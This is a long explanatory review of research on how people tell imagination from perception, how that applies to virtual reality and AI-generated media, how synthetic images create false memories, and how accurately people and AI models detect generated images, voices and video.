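If people judge reality from a combined signal, its strength should be measurable in the brain. In a 2023 study, Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people and found that activity in the same frontal areas tracked both the vividness of imagined objects and the visibility of seen ones. A program trained on the activity for one classified the other correctly only 52 or 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

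A more direct test appeared in *Neuron* in 2025. For *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues scanned people (26, according to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination from reality*) as they looked for diagonal lines in noise. The lines were there half the time. Participants also imagined lines, either in the direction they were looking for or at right angles to it, and reported how vivid they were. When they imagined the lines they were looking for, they more often said they saw them, even if the screen showed only noise. They also found their imagery more vivid when matching lines were on the screen.

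The scans pointed to the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects and faces. Its activity reflected the combined strength of what people saw and what they imagined. On trials when this activity was higher, people were more likely to judge that the lines were real, even if they had only imagined them. Its activity was also linked to that of a frontal network, including the anterior insula, that made a yes-or-no distinction between "real" and "not real". The researchers interpret this to mean that the fusiform gyrus supplies a graded signal and the frontal areas compare it with a threshold.

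The scans show that activity and judgment go together, but not that the activity causes the judgment. Deciding that the lines are there might itself send activity back to the fusiform gyrus. Dijkstra says in Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* that her group plans to stimulate the region and see whether things then seem more or less real, which is technically very difficult. The lines were also far simpler than anything people normally have to judge. The neuroscientist Thomas Pace told Live Science that real events usually reach several senses at once and unfold in a coherent order, and this experiment left such cues out.

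Brain scanners average over many thousands of neurons, so overlapping activity could come from separate cells that sit close together. In *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects in human ventral temporal cortex* (*Science*, April 2026), Wadia, Reed and colleagues addressed this by recording from single neurons in patients who already had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. The neurons were in the ventral temporal cortex, which contains the fusiform gyrus. About 80% of those that responded to pictures were each tuned to a particular combination of visual features. The more of that combination an object had, the more the neuron fired.

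Six patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. The team recorded 107 neurons with this kind of code during the task, and 43 of them (about 40%) became active again and followed the same code. Some of the overlap between seeing and imagining therefore comes from the same cells being active in both. The researchers could also reconstruct the imagined objects from the recordings, according to Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026).

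The result complicates the idea that imagery is a weaker version of seeing. According to Wadia, in Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026), the neurons that took part in imagining "reactivated with roughly equal strength". Imagery could still produce less activity in total, because most of the neurons did not reactivate. The researchers could also easily tell from the recordings whether a patient was seeing or imagining, so the brain might use that difference in pattern as well as, or instead of, total activity. The patients imagined things with their eyes closed, so the experiment did not test which of these they would rely on if imagery competed with visual input.

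Some theorists think vividness is the main evidence people use to tell seeing from imagining, while others propose a dedicated signal that marks an experience as real however vivid it is. In a conference poster, *How does your brain know what's real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) searched two existing sets of brain scans for areas where activity differed between seeing and imagining regardless of the object. They found candidates in the frontal, parietal and visual cortex, but have not yet tested whether people use any of them to judge reality.

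### Is strength enough?

The idea that strength separates the real from the imagined is older than these experiments. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume proposed that people experience vivid appearances as real and less vivid ones as imaginary. Thomas Reid objected in 1764 that sensation, memory, belief and imagination of the same object would then differ only in degree, which he found nonsensical.

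Reeves sides with Reid on vividness, since people can vividly imagine an impossible object without believing it is in front of them. They can also often summon a mental image and move it at will, which they can't do with a wall. Dijkstra accepts that plausibility matters too. She told Scientific American that someone who imagined a pink elephant "really, really vividly" would probably still not think it was real. Her group is now studying the influence of context.

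Reeves rescues Hume's idea by defining "strength" as a combination of vividness, plausibility, fidelity, lack of control and anything else that helps to distinguish imagery from reality. But if strength includes whatever makes an experience seem real, then strong experiences seem real almost by definition. It is more useful to ask how much each ingredient contributes, and the grating experiments provide evidence mostly about vividness.

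People could tell imagining from seeing by their sense of control rather than by vividness, since they usually know when they are trying to imagine something. Traces of mental effort similarly help them recognise a memory as a product of their own mind. The brain also seems to discount some sensations that people cause themselves, such as the movement of the visual scene when they move their eyes. But participants in the grating experiments were imagining on purpose and still mistook imagery for a real pattern. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the brain needs to suppress the effects of eye movements because they are as strong as those of real motion, whereas visual imagery is usually too weak to be mistaken for seeing.

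In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) start with what imagination is for. Someone can judge whether a couch will fit through a door by imagining turning it, but the simulation has to draw on what they have learned from seeing and moving objects. It is more efficient for the brain to imagine with the same system it uses to see. Keeping a second copy of all this knowledge just for imagining would prevent mix-ups but would be very wasteful. Copying only the current scene wouldn't work, just as a photograph of a video game shows where everything is but can't be used to run the game forward. Because seeing and imagining share a system, activity in that system might mean the person is doing either one.

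They consider two possible solutions. First, imagination might use only part of the system, leaving out fine sensory detail. The colour of the couch, for instance, doesn't affect whether it fits. But people sometimes need that detail, for example to avoid foods that look or taste like one that gave them food poisoning. People may also imagine the couch's colour for no particular reason.

A feeling of deliberate control could help people recognize imagination, but it can't settle every case, because images also come to mind uninvited and people deliberately control their attention when looking at real things. Richness can't settle every case either, so Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain must consider both and adjust the weight it gives each, since their value as evidence depends on the task. How the brain does this is still unknown.

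### From stripes to hallucinations

The threshold model suggests that a person could hallucinate because their imagery is too strong or their threshold is too low. Dijkstra suspects that the threshold is involved in schizophrenia, because researchers have linked the disorder to abnormalities in the prefrontal cortex and anterior insula. Scientific American describes a 2016 experiment in which healthy people listened for sentences in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those more prone to hallucinations were more likely to report hearing a voice, whether or not there was one.

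Not everyone who hallucinates believes what they see. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who are losing their sight see things that are not there, but generally know they are unreal. Lucid dreamers know they are dreaming even though the dream feels real. Crossing a threshold might explain why the experience feels real in these cases, but something else must explain why the person doesn't believe it is real.

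The neurologist Adam Zeman, of the University of Exeter, expects the *Neuron* study to be informative about clinical cases. But he thinks there is a big difference between judging whether a slight change in experience comes from the outside world and having a fully formed hallucination that one believes in for some time. Participants in the grating experiments made a single judgment about faint stripes shown for a few seconds at most. A person with a lasting hallucination has time to look again, ask someone else and consider whether it makes sense, so a theory of hallucination also has to explain why these checks fail. Dijkstra's group is now studying people with Parkinson's disease, about 40% of whom have visual hallucinations.

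## Do these mechanisms work on media made by a machine?

Someone watching a flood clip on her phone is perceiving it, whether a camera recorded it or an AI model generated it. Reality monitoring can only distinguish perceiving the clip from imagining it, so even a person who never confused the two would still not know whether the clip showed a real flood.

Most research on reality monitoring therefore addresses a different question from hers. Some of it still applies to synthetic media, because people judge where a clip came from in some of the same ways they judge where a memory came from.

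### Which parts of the theory carry over

The reality threshold helps little here. It matters when a signal is faint, like the stripes in the grating experiments. A bright phone screen produces a signal far above any plausible threshold, whether the clip was recorded or generated.

Traces of mental effort don't help either, because the viewer of a generated clip didn't make it. She also can't use her sense of control, since she can't change a real or generated clip by wanting it to look different.

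The more general skill of telling two external sources apart does carry over to machine-made media, though Raye and Johnson found this harder than telling an external source from oneself. People compare what they perceive with what they know about each source, which works better the more the sources differ. They can also take more time to check whether the event is plausible and whether anyone else reported it.

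Judging a clip is probably most like judging someone else's memory. Someone with a good generator can add convincing detail to pictures, just as a narrator can add it to a story.

Even a viewer who correctly identifies the source may not know what to believe. *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical paper on how people remember fiction, notes that a single source can convey both fact and fiction, as an educational children's book with fantasy elements does. An AI reconstruction of a documented crime also mixes the two. A viewer may know that a generator made the pictures without knowing which details the makers took from the court record and which the generator filled in.

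People often need outside help with such questions. In *Reality Monitoring*, a column from the early 2000s, Johnson calls the media, courts and universities "our cultural frontal lobes" because they do for a society some of the checking that the frontal lobes do for a person. The fact-checkers who traced the Nepal clips did this kind of checking. Johnson also warns that "an unhealthy skepticism would be as counterproductive as no skepticism at all". In *Reality monitoring and the media* (2007), she asks how people's trust in the media's own checks, or cynicism about them, affects what they make of the news.

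### Four predictions

The parts of the theory that carry over lead to four predictions about synthetic media without visible errors.

1. Sensory richness will not separate real from synthetic media. Vividness helps people recognise imagination because the brain usually leaves out some detail when it imagines. Generators learn from camera images, and their developers train them to reproduce the detail. Once both kinds of clip are equally detailed, detail has a likelihood ratio of about 1. People who go on treating it as a sign of reality will accept good fakes and doubt genuine footage that happens to be blurred. The prediction is wrong if people can still sort artifact-free clips by how much detail they contain.

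2. When the sensory evidence is equal, judgments will follow context, plausibility and bias. If looking at a clip leaves the odds unchanged, the viewer's answer has to come from something else, such as the caption, the account that posted it or a general readiness to say "real". Researchers can test this by showing the same clip with different captions. The verdicts should change with the caption.

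3. Knowledge of origin will fade from memory faster than content. People can often work out the source of an ordinary memory from its qualities, even if they never stored the source separately. They can't do this for a synthetic clip whose content gives no sign of its origin. If they learned from a label or a friend that a generator made it, that is a separate fact, and once they forget it they can't recover it from the remembered pictures.

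4. Expecting fakes will shift response bias more than sensitivity. A warning that many clips are fake doesn't tell the viewer which ones. It can easily make her readier to answer "synthetic", which lowers c. It can raise d′ only if it prompts her to look for differences that she would otherwise have missed, and there are fewer of these to find as artifacts disappear.

The imagery experiments showed that bias can shift a judgment about reality, but they only loosely support the prediction about expecting fakes. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect of imagining a grating did not depend on what people expected to see, so it isn't evidence about warnings.

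### Virtual reality as an intermediate case

A virtual reality (VR) headset shows its wearer a computer-generated world that responds to her movements. Like a viewer of synthetic video, she really is perceiving something a machine made, but the experience is much closer to being somewhere. Researchers call this feeling of being there "presence."

*Presence Is Reality*, a review by Singleton and Fotopoulou (2026), argues that the same mechanisms produce presence in VR and the ordinary sense that the world is real. People's heart rates rise when they stand at the edge of a virtual drop, even though they know there is no drop. On one account the review quotes, the body reacts before the thought "But I know that this isn't real" can stop it. Presence is also stronger when sight, sound and touch agree. Someone who swings a hand at a virtual champagne glass expects to feel it and see it fall, and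 if neither happens, the scene stops being convincing.

Knowing that a scene is virtual does make some difference. Singleton and Fotopoulou find little evidence that traumatic scenes in VR cause lasting conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, though there are case reports of exceptions. So someone wearing a headset can feel that a scene is real, and react to it, without believing in it. The review's larger claim, that presence and the sense of reality are continuous, is harder to establish. It rests partly on researchers using the two terms interchangeably, which may only mean that they use them loosely. Singleton and Fotopoulou call for experiments that compare presence and the sense of reality directly.

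Viewers can't tell whether a video is synthetic by reaching for a glass in it, because a genuine video wouldn't respond either. VR is more informative about how people later judge, from memory alone, whether an experience was real.

*The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality* (Rubo, Messerli and Munsch, 2021) reports an experiment with 30 model animals. The 19 participants saw each animal for five seconds, either as a physical figurine on a table, a computer model in VR, or the same computer model on a monitor. Each block used two of these formats. After each block, participants looked at pictures of the animals and said in which format they had seen each one.

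Participants chose the wrong source for 16.6% of the animals when choosing between VR and reality, and for 10.8% when choosing between the monitor and reality. They made the most errors, 25.6%, when choosing between VR and the monitor. Source monitoring theory would predict this, since those two formats used the same computer models and so had the most in common. When participants were highly confident, they were wrong most often about animals they had seen in VR.

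The pandemic cut the experiment short, and with so few people the difference between 16.6% and 10.8% is only moderately strong evidence (p = 0.03). In *Was it Real or Virtual?*, Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024) also found, among 29 participants, that people confuse memories of VR with memories of reality. *Electrophysiological correlates of contextual retrieval following virtual reality and desktop-based encoding* found that people remembered objects about equally well whether they had seen them in VR or on a monitor, so the confusion is probably not due to weaker memories of VR.

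Bonnail and colleagues also found that people used poor rendering as a sign that a memory came from VR. People have used malformed hands to identify AI images in the same way. Better headsets will remove the crude graphics. If the prediction about sensory richness is right, people will then confuse VR with reality more often, unless they can identify the source from something else about wearing a headset.

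### A brain signal for fake faces?

Brain scans might also show whether people judge synthetic images with the same mechanisms that separate seeing from imagining. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) scanned younger and older adults as they judged 40 photographs of real faces and 40 AI-generated faces. Each face appeared for three seconds, and participants then had three seconds to rate how likely it was to be real. After exclusions, the researchers analysed the ratings of 147 people and the brain scans of 126.

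Both younger and older adults rated AI-generated faces as more real, on average, than photographs of actual people, an effect called hyperrealism. On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), younger adults gave the generated faces an average of 0.43 and the photographs 0.18. Older adults gave them 1.28 and 0.17.

The generator was StyleGAN2, which dates from about 2020 and is old by current standards. The researchers chose a setting that produces varied faces but also more artifacts, then removed the visibly flawed faces by hand. This makes the experiment a reasonable guide to how people judge faces without obvious errors. But the photographs were a random sample from the generator's training set, so some of the difference in ratings could come from comparing hand-picked fakes with unselected photographs. However, anyone making a fake profile would also pick a good picture.

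In the scans, the anterior insula was less active when people rated a face as more real, and less active for generated faces than for photographs. Washburn and colleagues suggest that this region normally helps to signal that something is untrustworthy, and that generated faces don't trigger the signal. The scans can't show whether lower activity made the faces seem real or merely accompanied that judgment.

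The age difference also fits this explanation poorly. The gap between the ratings of fakes and photographs was more than four times as large in older adults as in younger ones, but the gap in insula activity was no larger. The researchers suggest that the insula may become less sensitive with age, or that other regions account for the difference. The fusiform gyrus and a nearby visual area responded more to generated faces than to photographs, especially in younger adults. The two sets of faces must therefore have differed in some way, even without obvious artifacts, so this experiment doesn't show what people do when the sensory evidence is equal.

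In the face study, more insula activity went with the answer "fake", the opposite of what one might expect from the 2025 imagery study. In the imagery study, activity in the anterior insula rose with the signal in the fusiform gyrus, and more activity went with the answer "real".

The two results may be compatible because the tasks were so different. People in the imagery study searched visual noise for faint lines, so the important event was finding the lines, which called for the answer "real". People in the face study could see every face clearly and looked for signs that something was wrong with it. Noticing something odd was the important event there, and it called for the answer "fake". Researchers have long linked the anterior insula to noticing whatever is important at the moment, so it could become more active in both cases. Scanning the same people during both tasks could test this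 explanation.

The region is also involved in many other tasks. Kwon (2026) combined brain scans of 540 people from 36 study comparisons and found a zone in the upper anterior insula that was active across several kinds of task. Activity there is therefore weak evidence that two tasks rely on the same process.

The word "fake" means different things in different studies. In *Visual categorisation of images of familiar objects based on their authenticity* (2025), Gabriel and colleagues asked 16 people in a scanner to tell real fruit, flowers and desserts from imitations, some of them crocheted. "Fake" referred to the object shown. All 300 pictures were photographs, so they would all have counted as real in the face study.

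### False memories from pictures

Reality monitoring becomes relevant again once a viewer has put her phone away and has only her memory to go by. A synthetic clip gives her the kind of visual detail that people normally take as a sign of real experience.

Psychologists were studying this risk with doctored photographs long before image generators existed. In one experiment, participants saw a faked picture of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) notes that half of them developed a complete or partial false memory over three interviews. Participants also did exercises during the interviews in which they imagined the event, so the photograph was not the only influence.

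A genuine photograph can also have this effect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which people heard about an invented incident from their schooldays. Of those who heard only the description, 23% formed false memories of the incident, compared with 65% of those who also received their real class photograph from that year. The photograph presumably gave people faces and details they could use to imagine the incident.

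News photographs can have a similar effect. Strange, Garry and colleagues showed people true and false headlines, half of them with photographs only loosely related to the story. The photographs led people to remember false news events immediately and confidently. This fits the prediction about context, because the pictures were not evidence that the events had happened. It also means a perfect detector of AI images would not prevent such errors.

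Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how AI-edited images and AI-generated videos affected 200 people's memory of original images. Participants looked at 24 images for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes and then saw a second set. Each group's second set contained either the original images, AI-edited versions, five-second AI videos made from the originals or AI videos made from the edited versions. The edits included adding a military vehicle and changing a bride's expression. Participants then answered questions about the original images, 12 of which had edited versions.

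| What participants saw second | False memories | Correct memories |
|---|---|---|
| The original images | 18.9% | 66.2% |
| AI videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% |
| AI-edited images | 31.4% | 53.9% |
| AI videos of the edited images | 38.7% | 43.8% |

In the remaining cases, participants said they were unsure. The edited videos roughly doubled the number of false memories, from 2.3 to 4.6 out of 12, and participants were more confident in them.

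Participants knew that the second set contained "filtered" versions, and a label on the images described them as AI-enhanced. They still made the errors, but every group saw such a label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced them. It also can't show that AI edits are more misleading than edits made by hand. Some people may have forgotten the original and guessed sensibly from the newer version, which is different from having a false memory.

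Video may not be necessary to create false memories. According to TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes*, both written descriptions and deepfake clips produced false memories of film remakes that were never made in an experiment with 436 people.

Learning how memory works doesn't seem to offer much protection against false memories. Buecken, Riesthuis and colleagues (2026), in *Trained but Still Tricked*, trained people to think about the sources of their memories and then tried to implant false ones. The training did not reduce reports of false memories among their 294 participants.

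### Remembering the content and forgetting the source

Knowledge of origin can fade faster than content only if people remember the content reasonably well. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) tested how well 54 people remembered faces. Participants rated the attractiveness of 16 real and 16 AI-generated faces without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and chose the one they had seen before. They chose correctly for 72.9% of the AI faces and 66.6% of the real ones.

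The researchers conclude that people might recognise AI faces better, but the results for the different kinds of pair suggest another explanation.

| The two faces in the pair | Correct when the familiar face was AI-generated | Correct when it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the same kind | 65.5% | 74.8% |
| One of each kind | 79.8% | 58.2% |

People did worse on pairs of AI faces than on pairs of real faces. The overall advantage for AI faces came entirely from the mixed pairs, in which people chose the AI face about 61% of the time although it was correct only half the time. They seem to have favoured AI faces rather than remembered them better. Perhaps the AI faces felt more familiar, whether or not people had seen them before.

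Participants also sorted the faces into real and AI-generated, and got about 65% right. Those who sorted more accurately were no better at remembering faces, although an experiment with 54 people could easily have missed a modest relationship. Participants sorted the faces while looking at them, so this task doesn't measure how long people remember whether a face was real or AI-generated.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing that, using ideas and text instead of pictures. Buschek and his co-authors asked 184 people to think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each. People did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. They were less accurate after using AI, and least accurate when they had used it for only one of the two steps. They also tended to overestimate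 their accuracy.

Each of these people was one of the two possible sources, so they could look for traces of their own effort. Someone trying to remember whether a flood clip was synthetic has no such traces and may do worse.

The problem could be worse for distressing events. *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details* suggests that people may picture misleading information about such events more vividly and absorb it more fully into their memory of the original event, especially as clues to its source fade.

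None of these experiments compared how quickly people forget content with how quickly they forget its origin. That would require showing people clips, telling them which were synthetic, and testing their memory of content and origin after several delays.

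## How accurately do people now detect AI-generated images, voices and video?

People have become worse at recognising AI-generated images as image generators have improved. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, which Das describes as close to chance.

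The 54% figure, like many headline figures in this field, seems to be a hit rate, the share of synthetic items that people correctly call synthetic. Whether it is close to chance depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of real items that the same people call synthetic. If they call a third of real photographs synthetic, 54% is well above chance, because someone who couldn't tell the two apart and called a third of all pictures synthetic would catch only about a third of the synthetic ones. The 54% would mean pure guessing only if people also called about 54% of real photographs synthetic.

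### Images

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) report both rates for the kind of photograph people submit in small legal disputes, such as a picture of a dented car or spoiled food. They collected 200 authentic photographs, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. Each generator made one picture per description, so they did not pick the best of several. Then 136 people with no special training each judged 10 authentic and 10 synthetic images.

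The participants classified 64.8% of the images correctly. They mistook 34.6% of the synthetic images for authentic ones and 35.8% of the authentic images for synthetic ones. Their accuracy varied greatly between generators.

| Generator | Images people called synthetic | d′ | Share correct in a half-real set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 0.33 | 56% |
| Flux 2 Max | 51.0% | 0.39 | 58% |
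| GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 0.68 | 63% |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 83.1% | 1.32 | 74% |
| Qwen Image Plus | 93.0% | 1.84 | 79% |

The last two columns combine each generator's hit rate with the overall false-alarm rate of 35.8%. Participants called Gemini 3 Pro Image pictures synthetic about 13 percentage points more often than authentic photographs, so they weren't just guessing. Tan and colleagues nevertheless call the results for Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max indistinguishable from chance, because the hit rates are near 50%. The d′ of 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro Image would still be of little use to a judge or an insurer.

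These six generators were all available at the same time, yet the gap between the easiest and the hardest to detect is much larger than the decline Das reports over several years. A study's result therefore depends heavily on which generators it includes.

Accuracy also depends on which pictures the researchers choose. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also reported 54% accuracy, for 165 people sorting Midjourney pictures from real photographs, but its 120 images were deliberately difficult. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well people detect the average AI picture. It is more relevant to pictures from careful forgers, who can also discard their failures. The study's starting hypothesis is that people overestimate their skill because they remember the fakes they caught and never find out about many of the others.

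The largest of these image tests, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, used older generators. It analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who played an online quiz, and found that 62% were correct. According to PC Gamer, the quiz drew on 350 real images and 700 from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. If players saw the two kinds in that proportion, answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%. The 62% is therefore hard to compare with the 64.8% that Tan and colleagues measured on a set in which half the images were real.

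### Faces

Two recent studies of faces made with ChatGPT produced almost opposite results.

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, gave ChatGPT real photographs and asked it to create an image of a fictional person for each, with a similar appearance, background and lighting. They then showed 110 people 96 faces each, half of them synthetic. The researchers estimate that participants judged 80% of the synthetic faces to be real, compared with 62% of the real ones, which is another case of hyperrealism.

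The average d′ was −0.50, so these participants must have picked up on some difference and read it the wrong way round.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on 20 portraits each. The synthetic portraits came from ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3, and the real ones from the same public collection that Kramer and colleagues used. The average score was 85.2%.

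Part of the gap comes from the mix of images. Two-thirds of Kim and Kim's portraits were synthetic, so someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67%. But the mix can't explain the whole gap, because Kramer and colleagues' participants would have scored only about 34% on the same mix if they had answered as they did in their own study.

The two studies' pictures probably differed more. Kramer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's images were more consistent in quality than the real photographs, so they adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each synthetic face to match its real counterpart. These adjustments could partly hide the texture and painting-like appearance that Kim and Kim's participants often relied on. The studies may also have tested different generators. Kramer and colleagues say ChatGPT passed their requests to DALL-E, a separate model, while Kim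 and Kim used ChatGPT's native image generation. Kim and Kim also gave participants feedback on four practice portraits.

Older participants were also less accurate in Kim and Kim's study. Among those who used a phone, accuracy was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional year of age, or about 24 points lower at 65 than at 25. Among those who used a computer, it was about 0.2 points lower per year. Participants chose their own device, so the screen may not explain the difference.

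Kramer and colleagues tested 115 other people with pictures of 100 celebrities and found that knowing a face well helped them accept real photographs of it but did not help them detect synthetic ones. Overall, participants correctly identified 32% of the synthetic pictures and 70% of the real ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. They accepted an estimated 59% of the real photographs of the least familiar celebrities and 79% of those of the most familiar. The estimated share of synthetic pictures they detected fell slightly, from 34% for the least familiar celebrities to 29% for the most familiar.

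Seeing real photographs for comparison did help. Another 127 people saw each picture between two photographs labelled as real, and they correctly identified 56% of the synthetic ones.

### Voices

Ivory and colleagues had 172 people aged 18 to 30 judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of each synthetic. The synthetic faces came from the image generator Adobe Firefly, and the synthetic voices were clones of real speakers made with a tool from ElevenLabs. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and could play each voice only once.

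| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items called synthetic | 57% | 51% |
| Real items called synthetic | 26% | 44% |
| Share correct | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| d′ | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The participants could barely tell the cloned voices from the real ones. The study compared one face generator with one voice-cloning tool, so it doesn't show that fake voices are always harder to detect than fake faces. A newer image generator or a cruder voice clone could narrow or reverse the gap.

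People who did well on faces did only slightly better on voices, and the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.053). Ivory and colleagues conclude that there may be no general ability to detect synthetic media. The evidence is fairly weak, because each person heard only 20 real and 20 cloned voices. Luck alone would give equally skilled people d′ scores with a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual standard deviation was 0.45. Luck therefore probably explains most of the differences in voice scores, and it would have made even a substantial link between the two skills hard to see.

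The participants did not seem to notice how much worse they were at judging voices than faces. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.74 for faces and 3.79 for voices. Ivory and colleagues also scored how well confidence tracked accuracy, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 means people are always more confident when they are right. The score was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. A simpler comparison found slightly higher average confidence in correct voice judgments than in wrong ones (3.83 against 3.74), but by either measure, someone's confidence that a voice was real was almost no evidence that it was.

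For pictures, confidence is a better, though imperfect, guide to accuracy. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose from about 30% when participants rated their confidence 2 out of 7 to 82% when they rated it 7, or completely certain.

### Video

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short, silent clips, half real and half AI-generated. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked, and they classified 60% correctly. The AI clips were made by animating a still image, extending real footage beyond the edges of its frame (outpainting), or generating a whole clip from a written description.

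| Kind of clip | Called AI-generated | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 79% | 1.16 |
| Outpainting | 49% | 0.33 |
| Text-to-video | 43% | 0.18 |
| Real footage | 36% | |

The d′ values compare each method's hit rate with the 36% for real footage. By this measure, people could hardly tell the text-to-video clips from real ones.

These results don't show that text-to-video is the most convincing method in general. Sarfraz and colleagues used Google's Veo 3 for the text-to-video clips and other generators for the rest, so the difference may come from Veo 3 being the best generator. There were also only six clips per method, which the designers had picked as the best of several attempts, so one unusual clip could noticeably change a method's average. Much of each outpainted clip is real footage, so a person who answers "real" is partly right.

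Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues answered "AI" for about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones. That is roughly 47% of all clips, when half were AI-generated, so on average they leaned slightly toward judging clips real, although the paper concludes that they tended to assume clips were synthetic. Natural scenery was the only kind of real footage that they labeled "AI" about half the time.

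### How much has changed since 2024?

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, first released as the preprint *As good as chance*, pooled 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The review's searches ended in October 2024, so it provides a baseline from older generators.

The preprint's title refers to pooled detection rates with margins of error that include 50%. That doesn't prove people were already guessing, partly because such a margin can cover some experiments in which people did well and others in which they did worse than chance, as Kramer and colleagues' participants later did. The margins are wide because the studies disagree. With over 86,000 participants, chance differences between people would alone leave very little uncertainty about the average.

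The other problem is that 50% is again the wrong comparison, because the pooled rates seem to cover only synthetic items. The company Ceartas has published a breakdown of the results in which people recognised 53% of synthetic images and 68% of real ones. For audio, the figures were 62% and 70%. If these figures are right, people called 53% of synthetic images synthetic but only 32% of real ones, which is clearly better than guessing. The comparison is rough, since the two rates may come from partly different sets of studies.

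Accuracy may have declined even though the 53% for older images is almost the same as the 54% that Das reports for models released since 2025. The review included only studies of high-quality deepfakes, so its images were probably harder to detect than the average AI picture of their time. Das's comparison of early and recent models is better evidence of a decline than a comparison between separate studies, which used different images and participants.

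Kim and Kim point out that viewers also see more AI images over time and may learn what to look for. Their participants who reported more exposure to AI scored higher, but age accounts for some of this difference because younger people tended to report more exposure. A falling detection rate means that generators have improved faster than viewers have learned to spot their output.

### Are people better than software?

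Tan and colleagues gave their images to four general-purpose AI models that can analyse pictures: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL. None of the models labelled an authentic photograph as synthetic, but they detected only 32% to 58% of the synthetic images. On average, they detected only 5.9% of the images generated by Gemini 3 Pro Image, while people detected 48.5%.

If real and synthetic images count equally, the models average 72% accuracy and the worst of them scores 66%, compared with 65% for people. The models' overall accuracy was lower, from 42% to 64%, but comparing that range with people's accuracy isn't fair. The models judged every image in the collection, and six out of seven were synthetic, while people saw equal numbers of each kind.

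A verdict of "synthetic" is much stronger evidence from a model than from the average participant, who was about 1.8 times as likely to give it for a synthetic image as for a real photograph (the likelihood ratio). Gemini 3 Flash identified 58% of the synthetic images and made no false alarms on 200 photographs. Even if its true false-alarm rate were 1%, which 200 photographs can't rule out, its likelihood ratio would be about 58. However, some of the photographs came from public collections, so the models may have seen them in training and could do worse on new ones.

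On average, the four models judged all the authentic photographs and 94% of the Gemini 3 Pro pictures to be real, so a verdict of "real" barely helps to distinguish that generator's pictures from photographs. All four models were also less accurate when they reported higher confidence.

Microsoft claims that its detection software identified at least 95% of the AI-generated images in its quiz, according to PC Gamer. Those images came from older generators. The figure is also another hit rate, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many real photographs the software labeled as AI-generated.

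People may still be better than detectors at spotting fake video. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two collections of clips. People did substantially better, particularly on the low-to-medium quality clips, where the detectors came close to chance. People tended to miss high-quality fakes, while the detectors tended to call real videos fake. Tan and colleagues' models made the opposite mistake with photographs, so doing well on one kind of material doesn't guarantee doing well on another.

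### From the test to the feed

Synthetic images may be much rarer in a social media feed or an insurance office than in these tests. If an insurer received 1,000 photographs, 10 of them synthetic, the average participant in Tan and colleagues' study would flag six or seven of the synthetic ones and about 354 real ones. In practice, someone who rarely sees a fake would probably become less ready to call anything synthetic, and so would wrongly flag many fewer real photographs but miss more fakes.

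All the participants in these experiments also knew that some items might be AI-generated. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has no such warning and may never wonder whether an item is real. Ivory and colleagues therefore suspect that people outside the laboratory are even more likely to assume that items are real, and catch fewer fakes than the participants did.

But a test usually removes information that people could use in daily life, such as who posted a picture or whether anyone else photographed the same event. The improvement from two genuine photographs of a celebrity shows how much even a little outside information can help. A test score measures how well people judge from the item alone, so they could do better or worse in everyday life.

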